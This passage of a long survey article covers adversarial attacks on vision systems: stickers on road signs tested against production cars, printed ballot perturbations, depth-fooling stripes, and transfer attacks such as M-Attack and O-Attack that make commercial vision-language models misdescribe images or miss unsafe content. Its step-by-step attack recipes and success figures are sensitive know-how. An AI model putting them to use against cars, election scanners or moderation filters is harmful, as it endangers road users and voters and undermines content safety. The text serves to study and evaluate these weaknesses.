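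| C2 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The two successful stickers worked on all three drives, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent when the original researchers transferred their attacks between models. One of the three attacks had fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars here. Transfer rates between research models were a poor guide to which attack would work on a car. Robust Physical Perturbations had the lowest published rate of the three, 18.9 per cent, but produced one of the two successes.

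Three drives is a small sample, since a sticker that hid the sign half the time would still fail on all three in one case out of eight. The researchers also drove at 5 mph, the limit in the car park they used. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to reach a sign 50 metres away, compared with less than 5 seconds at 25 mph. Faster driving gives the camera fewer chances to detect the sign, so the stickers might work better on a real street.

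Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is high, because it counts every car sold by five brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four brands.

### Why a stored sign is hard to hide

The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment. Wang and colleagues showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, took the sign away, waited for up to a minute and then drove past where it had stood. Three of the four cars reacted as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for three seconds at most, but these cars stored the sign and its position until they passed it.

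This makes hiding a sign much harder. Suppose the car has ten separate chances to detect a stop sign as it approaches, and a sticker defeats the detector 90 per cent of the time. If the chances are independent, the sticker has to win all ten, and the probability of that is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

For an attacker who puts up a fake sign, the stored result is an advantage. A fake that the detector accepts only 10 per cent of the time needs to succeed just once, and the probability of that is

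1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Earlier studies usually averaged the success rate over all frames or distances, without distinguishing between the two attackers. When Wang and colleagues recalculated published results to account for the stored sign, some attacks with success rates of about 50 to 90 per cent dropped to 6.6 per cent or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. The 2017 stop-sign test also looks weaker, because a car that stores signs might need only a few of the video frames in which the stickers failed to register the sign.

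Storage can't fully explain the failures, however. All six stickers failed on C1, which did not store stop signs, and the only car that any sticker fooled was C2, which did store them. The cars' models may differ too much from the public detectors for most stickers to transfer. Wang and colleagues say only that storage might be one major factor.

### Patches seen from the side

The view from a moving car also changes, and researchers often simulate this by rotating and shrinking a digital picture of the patch and pasting it into a photograph. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, compared that shortcut with real patches. They printed patches for seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book, and photographed each object from about 300 positions. The patches were white-box attacks on an image classifier, and each was meant to produce one chosen wrong answer. Overall they succeeded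 in 45.26 per cent of the photographs, but the rate depended heavily on the camera's position:

| Distance | Up to 15° from the front | 15–45° | Over 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.57% | 30.22% | 0.19% |
| 1–3 m | 60.71% | 48.96% | 66.89% |
| Over 3 m | 24.70% | 20.24% | – |

The real patches almost never worked in close photographs taken at steep angles, but the pasted pictures gave a predicted success rate of 59.85 per cent. A real patch seen from the side may be partly out of view, whereas a flat picture of one stays readable after the computer tilts it. Steep angles don't always protect the classifier, though, since the highest rate in the table is for steep angles at a medium distance.

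Yuan and Zhang propose building a 3D model of a scene from ordinary photographs, attaching the patch to the object in the model, and rendering new views. They report 99.30 per cent agreement with the physical photographs. This figure compares only the overall success rates, 45.96 and 45.26 per cent, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. At more than 3 metres and nearly head-on, their method predicted a success rate of 42.17 per cent, but the real rate was 24.70 per cent.

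They then rendered 28 street scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, adding patches meant to make a detector miss a road sign. The patches lost effectiveness faster than in close-up scenes of single objects, because the signs were smaller and the camera saw them at an angle. Unless the patches were made with the averaging method of Athalye and colleagues, which prepares a pattern for many views, they had almost no effect away from the view they were made for. These tests did not cover rain, motion blur, or driving systems that combine cameras with radar.

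### Ballots on paper

A sheet of paper in a scanner should be an easier target than a road sign, because the lighting and angle hardly vary. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) studied four classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in the bubble next to a candidate's name. They assumed that the attacker knows the model and controls a ballot printer. The printer adds a faint pattern to the blank bubble of the attacker's preferred candidate, and the classifier then counts the bubble as filled. The researchers trained the classifiers themselves and did not test any system used in US elections.

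The paper also calculates how many ballots the attacker has to alter. Suppose 100,000 people vote, with 50 per cent for candidate B, 48 per cent for A, and 2 per cent making no choice. On an altered ballot, a voter who made no choice counts as a vote for A. A voter for B appears to have marked both candidates, and the paper assumes that officials discard such votes. Votes for A don't change. An altered ballot therefore shifts the margin by one vote in 52 per cent of cases, and closing a gap of 2,000 votes takes about

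2,000 / 0.52 ≈ 3,850 ballots

To be 95 per cent sure of winning, the attacker needs about 4,800. Such an attack would leave about 2,400 discarded votes for B. A hand count would expose it, because a person looking at those ballots would see only one mark on each.

To find out which changes survive printing, Kamal and colleagues tested six attacks at six strengths on four classifiers, with 1,000 bubbles each time, which makes 144,000 printed and scanned pictures. Besides the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 measures, they used ℓ1, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. A panel of six election-security experts chose the strength at which each attack was still invisible on paper. The table gives robust accuracy at that strength for the three most effective attacks:

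| Classifier | Screen: ℓ∞ | Screen: ℓ2 | Screen: ℓ1 | Paper: ℓ∞ | Paper: ℓ2 | Paper: ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM (linear) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 58.3% | 55.2% | 60.3% |
| VGG-16 | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 100% | 94.6% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-20 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 98.9% | 97.1% |
| CaiT | 50.0% | 49.8% | 49.9% | 54.0% | 50.3% | 50.1% |

The ℓ2 attack was the strongest or tied for strongest against every classifier on digital files, but after printing the ℓ1 attack was the strongest against three of the four. Kamal and colleagues conclude that tests on digital files alone can be misleading. The clearest evidence comes from VGG-16, where the two attacks that had worked on every digital bubble had little or no effect after printing. The change in ranking is less certain for the other two classifiers. On CaiT, the results of the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks differ by only 0.2 points. On ResNet-20,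 the ℓ1 attack reduced accuracy on printed bubbles only from 97.6 to 97.1 per cent.

An accuracy of 50 per cent can mean that the attack succeeded completely, because this attacker only needs the model to misclassify blank bubbles. Half of the test bubbles were blank, and Kamal and colleagues note that the models often misclassified all of these and got every filled one right. ResNet-20's resistance on paper may not last, because the researchers printed patterns optimised for digital images and cleaned the scans with a separate neural network before classifying them. An attacker who designed the patterns for the printer and the cleaning step might do better.

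### Stripes that change the distance

Some visual attacks on vehicles cause errors other than misclassification. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack that makes stereo cameras estimate an object's distance incorrectly. The system may still correctly identify the object as a car.

A stereo system takes two pictures from slightly different positions and measures how far each point has shifted between them. Nearby points shift more:

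distance = focal length × gap between the cameras / shift

If two cameras with a focal length of 1,000 pixels are 0.3 metres apart, an object that shifts 10 pixels between their pictures is 30 metres away. To measure the shift, the software has to find the same point in both pictures, which is difficult on a striped surface because the stripes look alike. If the stripes repeat every 5 pixels and the software picks the neighbouring stripe, it measures 15 pixels instead of 10 and puts the object at 20 metres.

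In a driving test, the Florida team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The system behind it judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger automatic braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. A fence can also cause the error without an attacker. The university's announcement doesn't include success rates, and the researchers will present the full study in November 2026.

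### The case that researchers study the wrong attacks

Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that even an attack that works on a product may not be one that anybody would choose. In the standard experiment, the attacker receives a particular picture and may change it only slightly. The researchers looked for real attackers who have to follow these rules and found few convincing examples.

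Someone who wants cars to run a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag. This works against every model, but cars have to cope with missing signs anyway because the wind sometimes blows them down. A spammer can use any text that sells the product, without staying close to a particular message. Other attackers have to preserve some content. A pirated sports broadcast must remain watchable, for instance, but viewers will accept a crop or a coloured border that far exceeds the usual perturbation budgets.

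An attacker who can choose any input can also search for unaltered pictures that the model misclassifies. On CIFAR-10, this takes about 200 attempts on average with the best ordinary model but only about 16 with the most robust one, so adversarial training makes the model less secure against this attacker. Gilmer and colleagues objected to presenting research on small changes as security work without naming a plausible attacker, but they didn't want researchers to stop studying these changes, which can reveal a lot about how models learn.

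A weakness of the stop-sign argument is that a missing sign also affects human drivers, so someone will soon report it. A sticker that affects only machines can stay up for months, which may suit an attacker who wants the car maker to be blamed.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given defences against adversarial examples a low priority. Attackers choose the method that works with the fewest resources. Researchers usually measure those resources by the number of queries, which leaves out human effort. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 and the third-placed team 608. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so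 using fewer queries may have taken the winners more time.

The structure of a real system makes attacks even harder. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that each combine learned models with other methods. The first layers block attacks that depend on volume, such as repeated queries, and few events reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. The system also doesn't respond immediately. Attacks that use labels to follow a decision boundary need an answer to every query, so they would be very slow even if the first layers let the queries through.

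Research papers rarely consider such systems. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 78 examined only deep learning, and three gave a cost in money.

The argument is strongest for network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in computer traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders can't see such a detector's gradients and have no normal way to query it. Its inputs are also linked, so an attacker can't change each value freely, as they could with pixels in an image. Adding packets to a connection, for example, also changes the total number of bytes. The paper is not a neutral source on this question, because it proposes doing without a dedicated defence.

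### Cropped logos, wigs and strings from a video game

To find out what attackers do, Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to classify web pages by their appearance. Human analysts decide the cases that the detector classifies with low confidence.

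The researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among these uncertain pages. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the phishers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring parts of the page, and none had used optimisation. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has a website where anyone can download screenshots of all 100. In a later talk, *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?*, Anderson and Roundy (2023) listed 11 such tactics.

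The 100 pages can't be used to calculate a rate. Vassilev and colleagues report 4,600 uncertain pages, while the researchers' own slides give about 9,000 for July 2022 alone. According to the slides, most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data, and the team examined only a small subset of the rest.

A phishing page with a blurred logo is an adversarial example because the phisher altered it on purpose, the detector had trouble with it, and a person would still recognise the brand. The evidence supports the claim that attackers don't compute gradients, but it shows that they do use adversarial examples. Spammers were likewise adding innocent words by hand in 2004.

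Face recognition has attracted fraud on a larger scale. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a company that checks identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or held up pictures or videos of someone else to claim unemployment benefits. US prosecutors said in 2022 that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

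The 80,000 figure counts attempts that ID.me detected, not successful ones. Many differ from the attacks in the research literature. If a fraudster holds up a photograph of the victim, the face matcher correctly identifies the face, and the weak point is the check that a live person is in front of the camera. The New Jersey man succeeded with wigs, a simpler method than the patterned eyeglass frames researchers used to fool face recognition in 2016.

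The best-known malware case comes from researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber, who found in 2019 that Cylance's malware detector was biased in favour of a certain video game. When they appended strings from the game's files to malicious programs, the detector let through all ten of that May's most common types of malware and nearly 90 per cent of a larger sample of 384. The added strings don't change what the program does, so this is the good-word attack on spam filters applied to malware detection. Vassilev and colleagues list it with several other demonstrations, including one against Proofpoint's email filter, and say that none led to real-world attacks.

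In *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, Miao and co-authors (2023) tested the phishing detector in Google Chrome, which was producing more than 3.5 million warnings a week in July 2022. They report that altered phishing pages could completely bypass its image classifier. But a page also has to get past a list of known bad addresses and a second, simpler classifier.

Licence-plate readers are another likely target, because drivers can save money by avoiding tolls and fines. In 2025, the musician Benn Jordan, a critic of the cameras, demonstrated a weakness in a video. He printed patterns on a number plate that confused plate-recognition software but left the number readable to people. A driver who only wants to avoid a toll can cover the plate with tape or mud instead.

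### What the missing reports are worth

Apruzzese and colleagues end their slides by asking again whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)." In their own study, the public database contained no adversarial examples, but one company's records contained at least 100. Incident databases include only attacks that someone notices and reports, and a phishing page that gets past a detector has been classified as harmless.

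The company's records are also incomplete, because they contain only pages the detector was unsure about. Gradient attacks can make a model very confident in a wrong answer, as they did with the altered panda, and a phishing page altered this way would never have reached the analysts. If an attacker stopped as soon as the label changed, the page would be close to the decision boundary and might have been included in the sample. The absence of gradient attacks among the uncertain pages is therefore only weak evidence that there were none among the pages the detector confidently passed.

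Attackers could also get similar results without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to the sceptics by considering an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the best one at each step. The gradient mainly helps an attacker choose which changes to try, so an attacker without it needs more attempts.

Better logs could settle much of this. For each decision, a company would have to store the original input, the exact version the model received after resizing, the model's version and scores, and the whole system's final decision. It would also have to keep each account's query history, since a long series of nearly identical inputs suggests that someone is searching for the model's decision boundary. When someone later discovers that a page was malicious, analysts could run it through the old model again.

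Analysts could find out how an attacker altered a logo on a phishing page by subtracting the genuine logo, which is public, from the altered one. Blurring and cropping leave obvious traces. If the difference is a faint pattern whose signs mostly match those of the gradient of the detector or a similar model, the attacker probably used optimisation.

Analysts would also have to check a random sample of the pages that the detector confidently passed. If they found no attacks among 3,000 pages, they could be 95 per cent sure that the rate was below about one in 1,000. A service that passes a million pages a day could still be letting through up to about 1,000 attacks daily.

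For cars, random checks would find little, because altered signs are probably very rare. A car could instead save camera frames when the recognised sign did not match the map, or when the driver braked soon after a reading. The maker would then have to protect a large collection of street pictures, including faces and number plates, from ordinary data theft.

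## 2021–2026: Models that read images and text together

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures in ordinary language. People upload photographs to these models in chatbots, and developers use them to moderate images, operate computers and plan robots' movements. A vision-language model can give any answer it can put into words, whereas a road-sign recogniser can only pick a class from a fixed list, so a misled vision-language model can make mistakes that its developers never considered.

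### How a picture becomes tokens

A language model converts each token of text into a list of numbers before it does anything else. A vision-language model produces similar lists from a picture:

1. It cuts the picture into small squares. If each square is 16 by 16 pixels, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 squares.
2. A neural network called the image encoder turns each square into a list of numbers that also reflects the rest of the picture.
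3. Another set of weights, the projection, converts these lists into the format that the language model uses for words.
4. The language model receives the image tokens together with the tokens of the question. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and usually continues the answer with one of the highest-scoring tokens.

The image encoder is often CLIP or a similar model such as Google's SigLIP, both of which learn by matching pictures with captions. Like older image classifiers, these encoders are vulnerable to faint changes in the pixels. The language model receives the image only as tokens from the encoder, so if the tokens for an altered stop sign resemble those for a speed-limit sign, little in them indicates a stop sign.

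Many products also use the same few encoders. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, warns that a weakness in a shared encoder affects everything built on it. In line with this, *Mirage in the Eyes* (2025) reports that altered pictures transfer better between models whose encoders have the same architecture.

### An apple labelled "iPod"

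The simplest attack on these models requires only pen and paper. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh and colleagues at OpenAI stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. A person can read the label and still see an apple. CLIP probably learned to rely on written words because the words visible in a web picture often appear in its caption too.

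Current models also give misleading text too much weight. In *REDPHYS*, Lou, Zheng and Zhao (2026) asked 13 vision-language models multiple-choice questions about physical scenes. Adding a second picture that contained only misleading text, such as "Main object: stop sign", raised the average share of wrong answers from 32.9 to 49.4 per cent. In a separate test of three models on medical questions, the same trick led to wrong answers in 59 to 90 per cent of cases.

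This differs slightly from the apple test because the text came in a separate picture, and the models may have taken it for part of the question. A label on an object might have less effect. An attacker can also hide text from the user by using words that appear only when a program shrinks the picture.

### From "stop" to "go" at a red light

NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, published in January 2026, applies the older pixel attacks to PaliGemma 2, an open Google model that combines SigLIP with the language model Gemma 2. When the researchers showed the model a red traffic light and asked, "should I stop or go?", it answered "stop".

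PaliGemma 2 was set to choose the token with the highest score, so the researchers looked for pixel changes that minimise

loss = −(score of "go" − score of "stop")

They used projected gradient descent, as an attacker would with an ordinary classifier. The scores changed as follows:

| Step | Score of "stop" | Score of "go" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.1 | 11.8 |
| 8 | 9.1 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 7.0 | 13.6 |
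| 20 | 5.6 | 13.7 |

"Go" was ahead by step 8. By step 20 it led by 8.1, which made it about 3,400 times as probable as "stop". Most of this lead came from lowering the score of "stop", which fell by 7.6 after step 4, while the score of "go" rose by 1.9.

The researchers then replaced "go" with "eject" in the formula, and the model answered "eject". A program that expects only "stop" or "go" may not handle this safely. NVIDIA therefore advises developers to check the model's output and have separate safety controls.

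The researchers also optimised a small square within the picture, as a stand-in for a sticker. This worked on the digital file, but only if the square was in exactly the right place, so they considered it unlikely to work as a real sticker. An attacker could make it more reliable by averaging over many positions and lighting conditions, the method used for the printed turtle. Exact placement may be easier against AI agents that work from screenshots, because an attacker who buys a banner advertisement controls some of the pixels.

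The demonstration used one photograph, and the attacker had the model's weights and knew the exact wording of the question. It shows that the old method still works on the new architecture, but not that anyone could do the same to a commercial model whose weights are secret.

### Changing what commercial models describe

For commercial models, attackers rely on transfer. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, introduced a method called M-Attack. The attacker chooses a source picture, which people will see, and a target picture, which the model should describe instead. The attacker then repeats three steps 300 times:

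1. Cut a random piece out of the source picture, covering at least half of it, and enlarge the piece to full size.
2. Use three public versions of CLIP to turn this piece and a piece of the target picture into lists of numbers, and measure how similar the lists are.
3. Change the pixels slightly to make the lists more similar, but keep every pixel value within 16 brightness levels of the original.

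Earlier attacks compared whole pictures and produced changes that looked like random noise. Commercial models ignored the noise or described the picture as "blurry" or "abstract". Comparing random pieces instead means each part of the picture has to resemble the target on its own, so the changes contain recognisable details.

The researchers had the commercial model describe both the altered picture and the target. A language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.3 counted as a success. On 100 pictures, M-Attack succeeded 95 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 78 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 29 per cent against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

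Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, later tested newer models with 1,000 pairs of pictures and a stricter threshold of 0.5. They compared M-Attack, its successor M-Attack-V2 and their own O-Attack:

| Model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 46.5% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 76.4% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2% | 66.7% | 80.9% |
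| Grok 4.3 | 37.6% | 79.6% | 85.7% |
| Step 3.7 | 17.0% | 46.3% | 70.6% |
| Average of ten commercial models | 36.2% | 65.5% | 77.1% |

O-Attack uses the same three versions of CLIP as M-Attack, but compares the pictures at several late layers of each network instead of only the last. It also switches off parts of the networks at random while it searches, and favours changes that work about equally well on all three. This makes the result less dependent on the quirks of any one network. Each picture takes about four minutes on a single consumer graphics card, without sending the commercial model any test queries.

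These success rates depend on two choices that favour the attacker. The first is the budget of 16 levels, four times what RobustBench uses for ImageNet. With a budget of 8 levels, O-Attack's average success on six of the models fell from 81.4 to 47.7 per cent. With a budget of 4 levels, M-Attack's success on GPT-4o fell from 95 to 26 per cent.

The second is the similarity threshold. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) tested M-Attack-V2 on GPT-5.4 and found success rates of 5.5 per cent at a threshold of 0.8 and 0.6 per cent at 0.9. The attack can make a model describe something related to the target, but rarely the same scene in detail. An attacker needs that much detail to plant a particular false scene, but not to make the model miss a stop sign.

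When Nie and colleagues asked six models questions about the altered photographs, average accuracy fell from 60.7 to 16.1 per cent, so the alterations hid most of the useful information about the originals. They also asked models to flag violent, sexual and other unsafe pictures. Altering the pictures cut GPT-5.5's detection rate from 76.3 to 9.1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7 to 1 per cent. People who post banned pictures already try to get past filters, so they have a plausible motive for using this attack. But a real platform has other defences that the test did not include.

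The altered pictures also work in consumer products. In examples from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog when used through their ordinary web pages.

### Questions about driving and robot arms

A false description matters more if a machine acts on it. The study by Lou and colleagues used 832 questions about scenes such as traffic and robot arms, for example which way a vehicle will turn or whether a gripper has completed its task. For each question, an AI system picked a plausible wrong answer and generated a target picture in which that answer was right. The attacks then pushed the original picture towards the target, without access to the model under test.

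The researchers counted every wrong answer as a success for the attack, including those the model would have given anyway. The figures therefore have to be compared with the error rate on unaltered pictures:

| What the attacker changed | Average share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.9% |
| Pixels in a limited region (PhysPatch) | 33.0% |
| The whole picture, by visibly blending in 30% of the target | 44.8% |
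| The whole picture, with M-Attack | 46.3% |
| The whole picture, with AnyAttack | 49.9% |
| The whole picture, with Chain-of-Attack | 54.6% |
| The question, by adding a false statement or instruction | 64.8% |

M-Attack did only slightly better than the crude visible blend, although its changes are much harder to see. The rise from 32.9 to 46.3 per cent means it made wrong at least about 20 per cent of the answers that would have been correct. For Chain-of-Attack, which also uses computer-generated captions, the figure is at least about 32 per cent.

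The measured success of AnyAttack, which uses a ready-made network to produce the changes in under a second, depends heavily on how success is defined. In the tests by Nie and colleagues, it made commercial models describe the target only 2.1 per cent of the time. Here it raised the error rate by 17 points. The results differ because an attack can make an answer wrong without making the model describe the target.

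The PhysPatch result is only weak reassurance about stickers, because the attack changed each pixel in its region by at most 16 levels, whereas a real sticker can have any colour.

Lou and colleagues also tested three defences that clean the input before the model receives it. FreqPure, which filters out patterns typical of pixel-altering attacks, worked best against them. It reduced the share of wrong answers under FOA-Attack, a successor to M-Attack, from 48.1 to 42.4 per cent. For Gemini 3 Flash, it undid about half the damage. None of the defences helped much against misleading text in a second picture.

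The attacks were not designed to get past these defences, and similar cleaning steps for ordinary classifiers failed against adaptive attacks. The researchers did not test adversarial training, the defence that has held up best for classifiers.

### A printed pattern in a moving scene

In *Across Viewpoints and Time*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether one printed pattern can mislead models that process video. Some of these models recognise what a person is doing, and others predict what the person will do next in a kitchen. The attacker has full access to the model and sticks the pattern on an object, but can't control how the object or the camera moves afterwards.

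The researchers therefore optimised the pattern on many videos, making it follow the recorded movement of a surface and leaving out the parts that a hand covered. On new kitchen videos, the pattern turned an average of 41.1 per cent of three models' correct predictions into wrong ones. A plain black patch did this to 4.4 per cent, and a pattern optimised for a fixed place in the centre of the picture did it to 6.6 per cent.

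Printing made little difference. The researchers filmed their own scenes and tested Meta's video model V-JEPA 2, first inserting the pattern digitally and then filming printed copies:

| Task | Digital pattern | Printed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next action | 32.4% | 32.1% |
| Recognising the current action | 25.8% | 28.2% |

In the ballot study, by contrast, printing made several attacks almost useless. Those attacks used faint changes optimised for digital images, while this pattern could use any colours and was optimised for changing views. Strong simulated blur still weakened the pattern, and its success rate on kitchen predictions fell from 40.5 per cent on familiar videos and movements to 28.8 per cent when both were new. The pattern also only had to cause a wrong answer, not a specific one.

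### Do size, reasoning and cross-checks help?

Larger models make fewer mistakes on unaltered pictures, but this advantage can disappear under attack. In tests by Lou and colleagues, the 9-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5 answered 31.1 per cent of ordinary questions wrongly, compared with 27.2 per cent for the 122-billion-weight version. Under M-Attack, the rates were 46.2 and 46.3 per cent. Misleading text in a second picture raised the larger model's error rate by 22 percentage points and the smaller one's by 16. Attacks made on CLIP also transferred to the Qwen3.5 models, even though these models learn from pictures and text together from the start instead of adding a separately trained encoder.

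The researchers conclude that extra training in physical reasoning doesn't make models robust either, because NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason models had some of the highest error rates. That comparison is partly unfair, since these models are small and make many mistakes even on unaltered pictures. Cosmos-Reason2-8B did better than Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it was built from, in ten of the twelve tests. It tied on Chain-of-Attack and did worse when the question contained false statements. The extra training may therefore have helped a little against altered pictures.

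There is better evidence that some newer models are harder to fool with existing attacks. At a similarity threshold of 0.8, M-Attack-V2 succeeded 39.5 per cent of the time on GPT-4o but only 5.5 per cent on GPT-5.4. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) also found that small GPT-5 models resisted attacks better than small GPT-4.1 models. But Claude did not improve between versions 4.6 and 4.7, on which attacks succeeded 21.5 and 23.5 per cent of the time.

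New attacks have also caught up quickly. O-Attack had a much higher success rate on GPT-5.4 than earlier methods. In October 2026, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* reported that its attack had an average success rate of 66.7 per cent across three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the attack succeeded 55.7 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for the best earlier attack in the comparison.

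Reasoning before answering helps little. M-Attack succeeded 94 per cent of the time on OpenAI's reasoning model o1, almost the same as on GPT-4o. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning reduced the rate only from 37 to 35 per cent. Newer models show the same pattern:

- *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which introduced M-Attack-V2, reports success rates of 100, 96 and 99 per cent on GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort.
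- *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) used the strict threshold of 0.9. M-Attack-V2 succeeded 6.5 per cent of the time on Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning and 8 per cent with it.
- O-Attack's success on GPT-5.5 rose from 64 per cent without reasoning to 70 per cent with high effort.

Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the reasoning and ordinary versions process the picture with similar components, and the model reasons only in text. If its description of the picture is false, further reasoning doesn't recover the original picture.

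Letting a model look at the picture again has mixed results. Lou and colleagues gave models tools to zoom in on parts of a picture and rotate them. Depending on the model, the tools lowered the average error rate under visual attacks by up to 5.7 points or raised it by up to 5 points. Zooming corrected some errors, but the tools were still operating on the altered picture. In another agent, zooming made some attacks more effective, probably because attacks such as M-Attack are optimised on enlarged pieces of the picture.

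A model could also check the text against the picture, but current models don't do this reliably. When the attacker added a false statement or instruction to the question and left the picture unaltered, the models gave wrong answers 64.8 per cent of the time, even though the picture contradicted the added text. A defence called BlueSuffix rewrites suspicious questions and adds a protective instruction, so it doesn't depend on the model detecting the contradiction. It reduced the error rate on nine of the models from 65.6 to 43.9 per cent.

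Checking a picture against its accompanying text can fail if the attacker controls both. *On Success and Simplicity* describes a test in which models had to decide whether an altered picture matched an altered sentence. An earlier attack succeeded 64.7 per cent of the time on a Qwen2.5-VL model with 3 billion weights and 66.6 per cent on one with 7 billion. Some text, such as the question "should I stop or go?", contains nothing to check the picture against. A useful check needs evidence that doesn't come from the altered pixels, such as a map that shows a stop sign at the junction.

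## 2018–2026: What law and official guidance cover

Congress passed the main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), in 1986 to deal with people who break into computers. It is unclear whether the Act also covers someone who misleads a car by putting a sticker on a road sign. Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, a team of lawyers and computer scientists at the University of Washington, examined this question in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018) by applying the Act to hypothetical cases. Three of them had helped make the stop-sign stickers of 2017.

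### Is a sticker unauthorised access?

In one of these cases, an engineer at a driverless-car company finds a way to deface a stop sign so that a car accelerates instead of stopping. The company's founder takes his own cars off the road and defaces the signs near a competitor's plant. One of the competitor's cars misses a stop sign, hits another vehicle and injures someone.

The CFAA bans access to a computer without authorisation. It also bans knowingly transmitting "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation. The founder never got into the car's computer in the usual sense, so a prosecutor would probably rely on the second ban and argue that the altered sign transmitted information to the car. Courts have read the Act broadly when public safety was at risk. In *United States v. Mitra*, the defendant jammed a police and emergency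 dispatch station with a radio signal, which the court accepted as a transmission. If the founder had caused the same crash by altering the car's firmware, the Act would almost certainly apply.

The defence could reply that the founder bypassed no security measure, and that changing a street's appearance is hardly a "transmission". It could cite *United States v. Kane*, in which a gambler found that he could trigger a win on a poker machine by pressing its buttons in a certain order. The court agreed that the machine was a computer protected by the Act, but refused to apply the Act because he had not circumvented any protection. Calo and colleagues consider the arguments for and against applying the Act to the founder about equally strong.

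A broad reading of the Act would also cover people who have done nothing obviously wrong. Someone who wears makeup to defeat face recognition, for example, is sending misleading information to a computer, and the Act also punishes failed attempts.

Poisoning raises the same question. In another hypothetical case, a start-up asks internet users to rate pictures of behaviour as risky or cautious, and trains a credit-scoring model on the ratings. Teenagers submit thousands of skateboarding pictures and rate them all as cautious, and one of them, whose social media page is full of skateboarding, gets a loan and defaults. They would have violated the Act if they had broken into the database to change the ratings, but they only used the website as the start-up intended, so a court might treat them like the gambler. SC Media, reporting on a talk at the Black Hat security conference, also wrote that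 attacks on machine learning vary widely in their potential illegality.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that people exceed their authorised access if they enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, but not if they misuse access they already have. This makes it harder to call a sticker unauthorised access, because a car's camera is open to anything in front of it. But the case did not concern the ban on causing damage, so it doesn't settle what would happen to the founder.

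Calo and colleagues also worried that the Act, which has no exception for research, would deter people from testing real systems. In 2022, the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge researchers who test security in good faith. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing under the Act.

The founder could be prosecuted for damaging the sign and injuring someone whether or not the CFAA covers the attack. The uncertainty matters more for the company that made the car, because the Act creates no liability for selling a product with weaknesses. Calo and colleagues suggest that the Federal Trade Commission, which already pursues companies with poor data security, could treat a failure to resist known attacks as an unfair business practice.

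### Two definitions of a data breach

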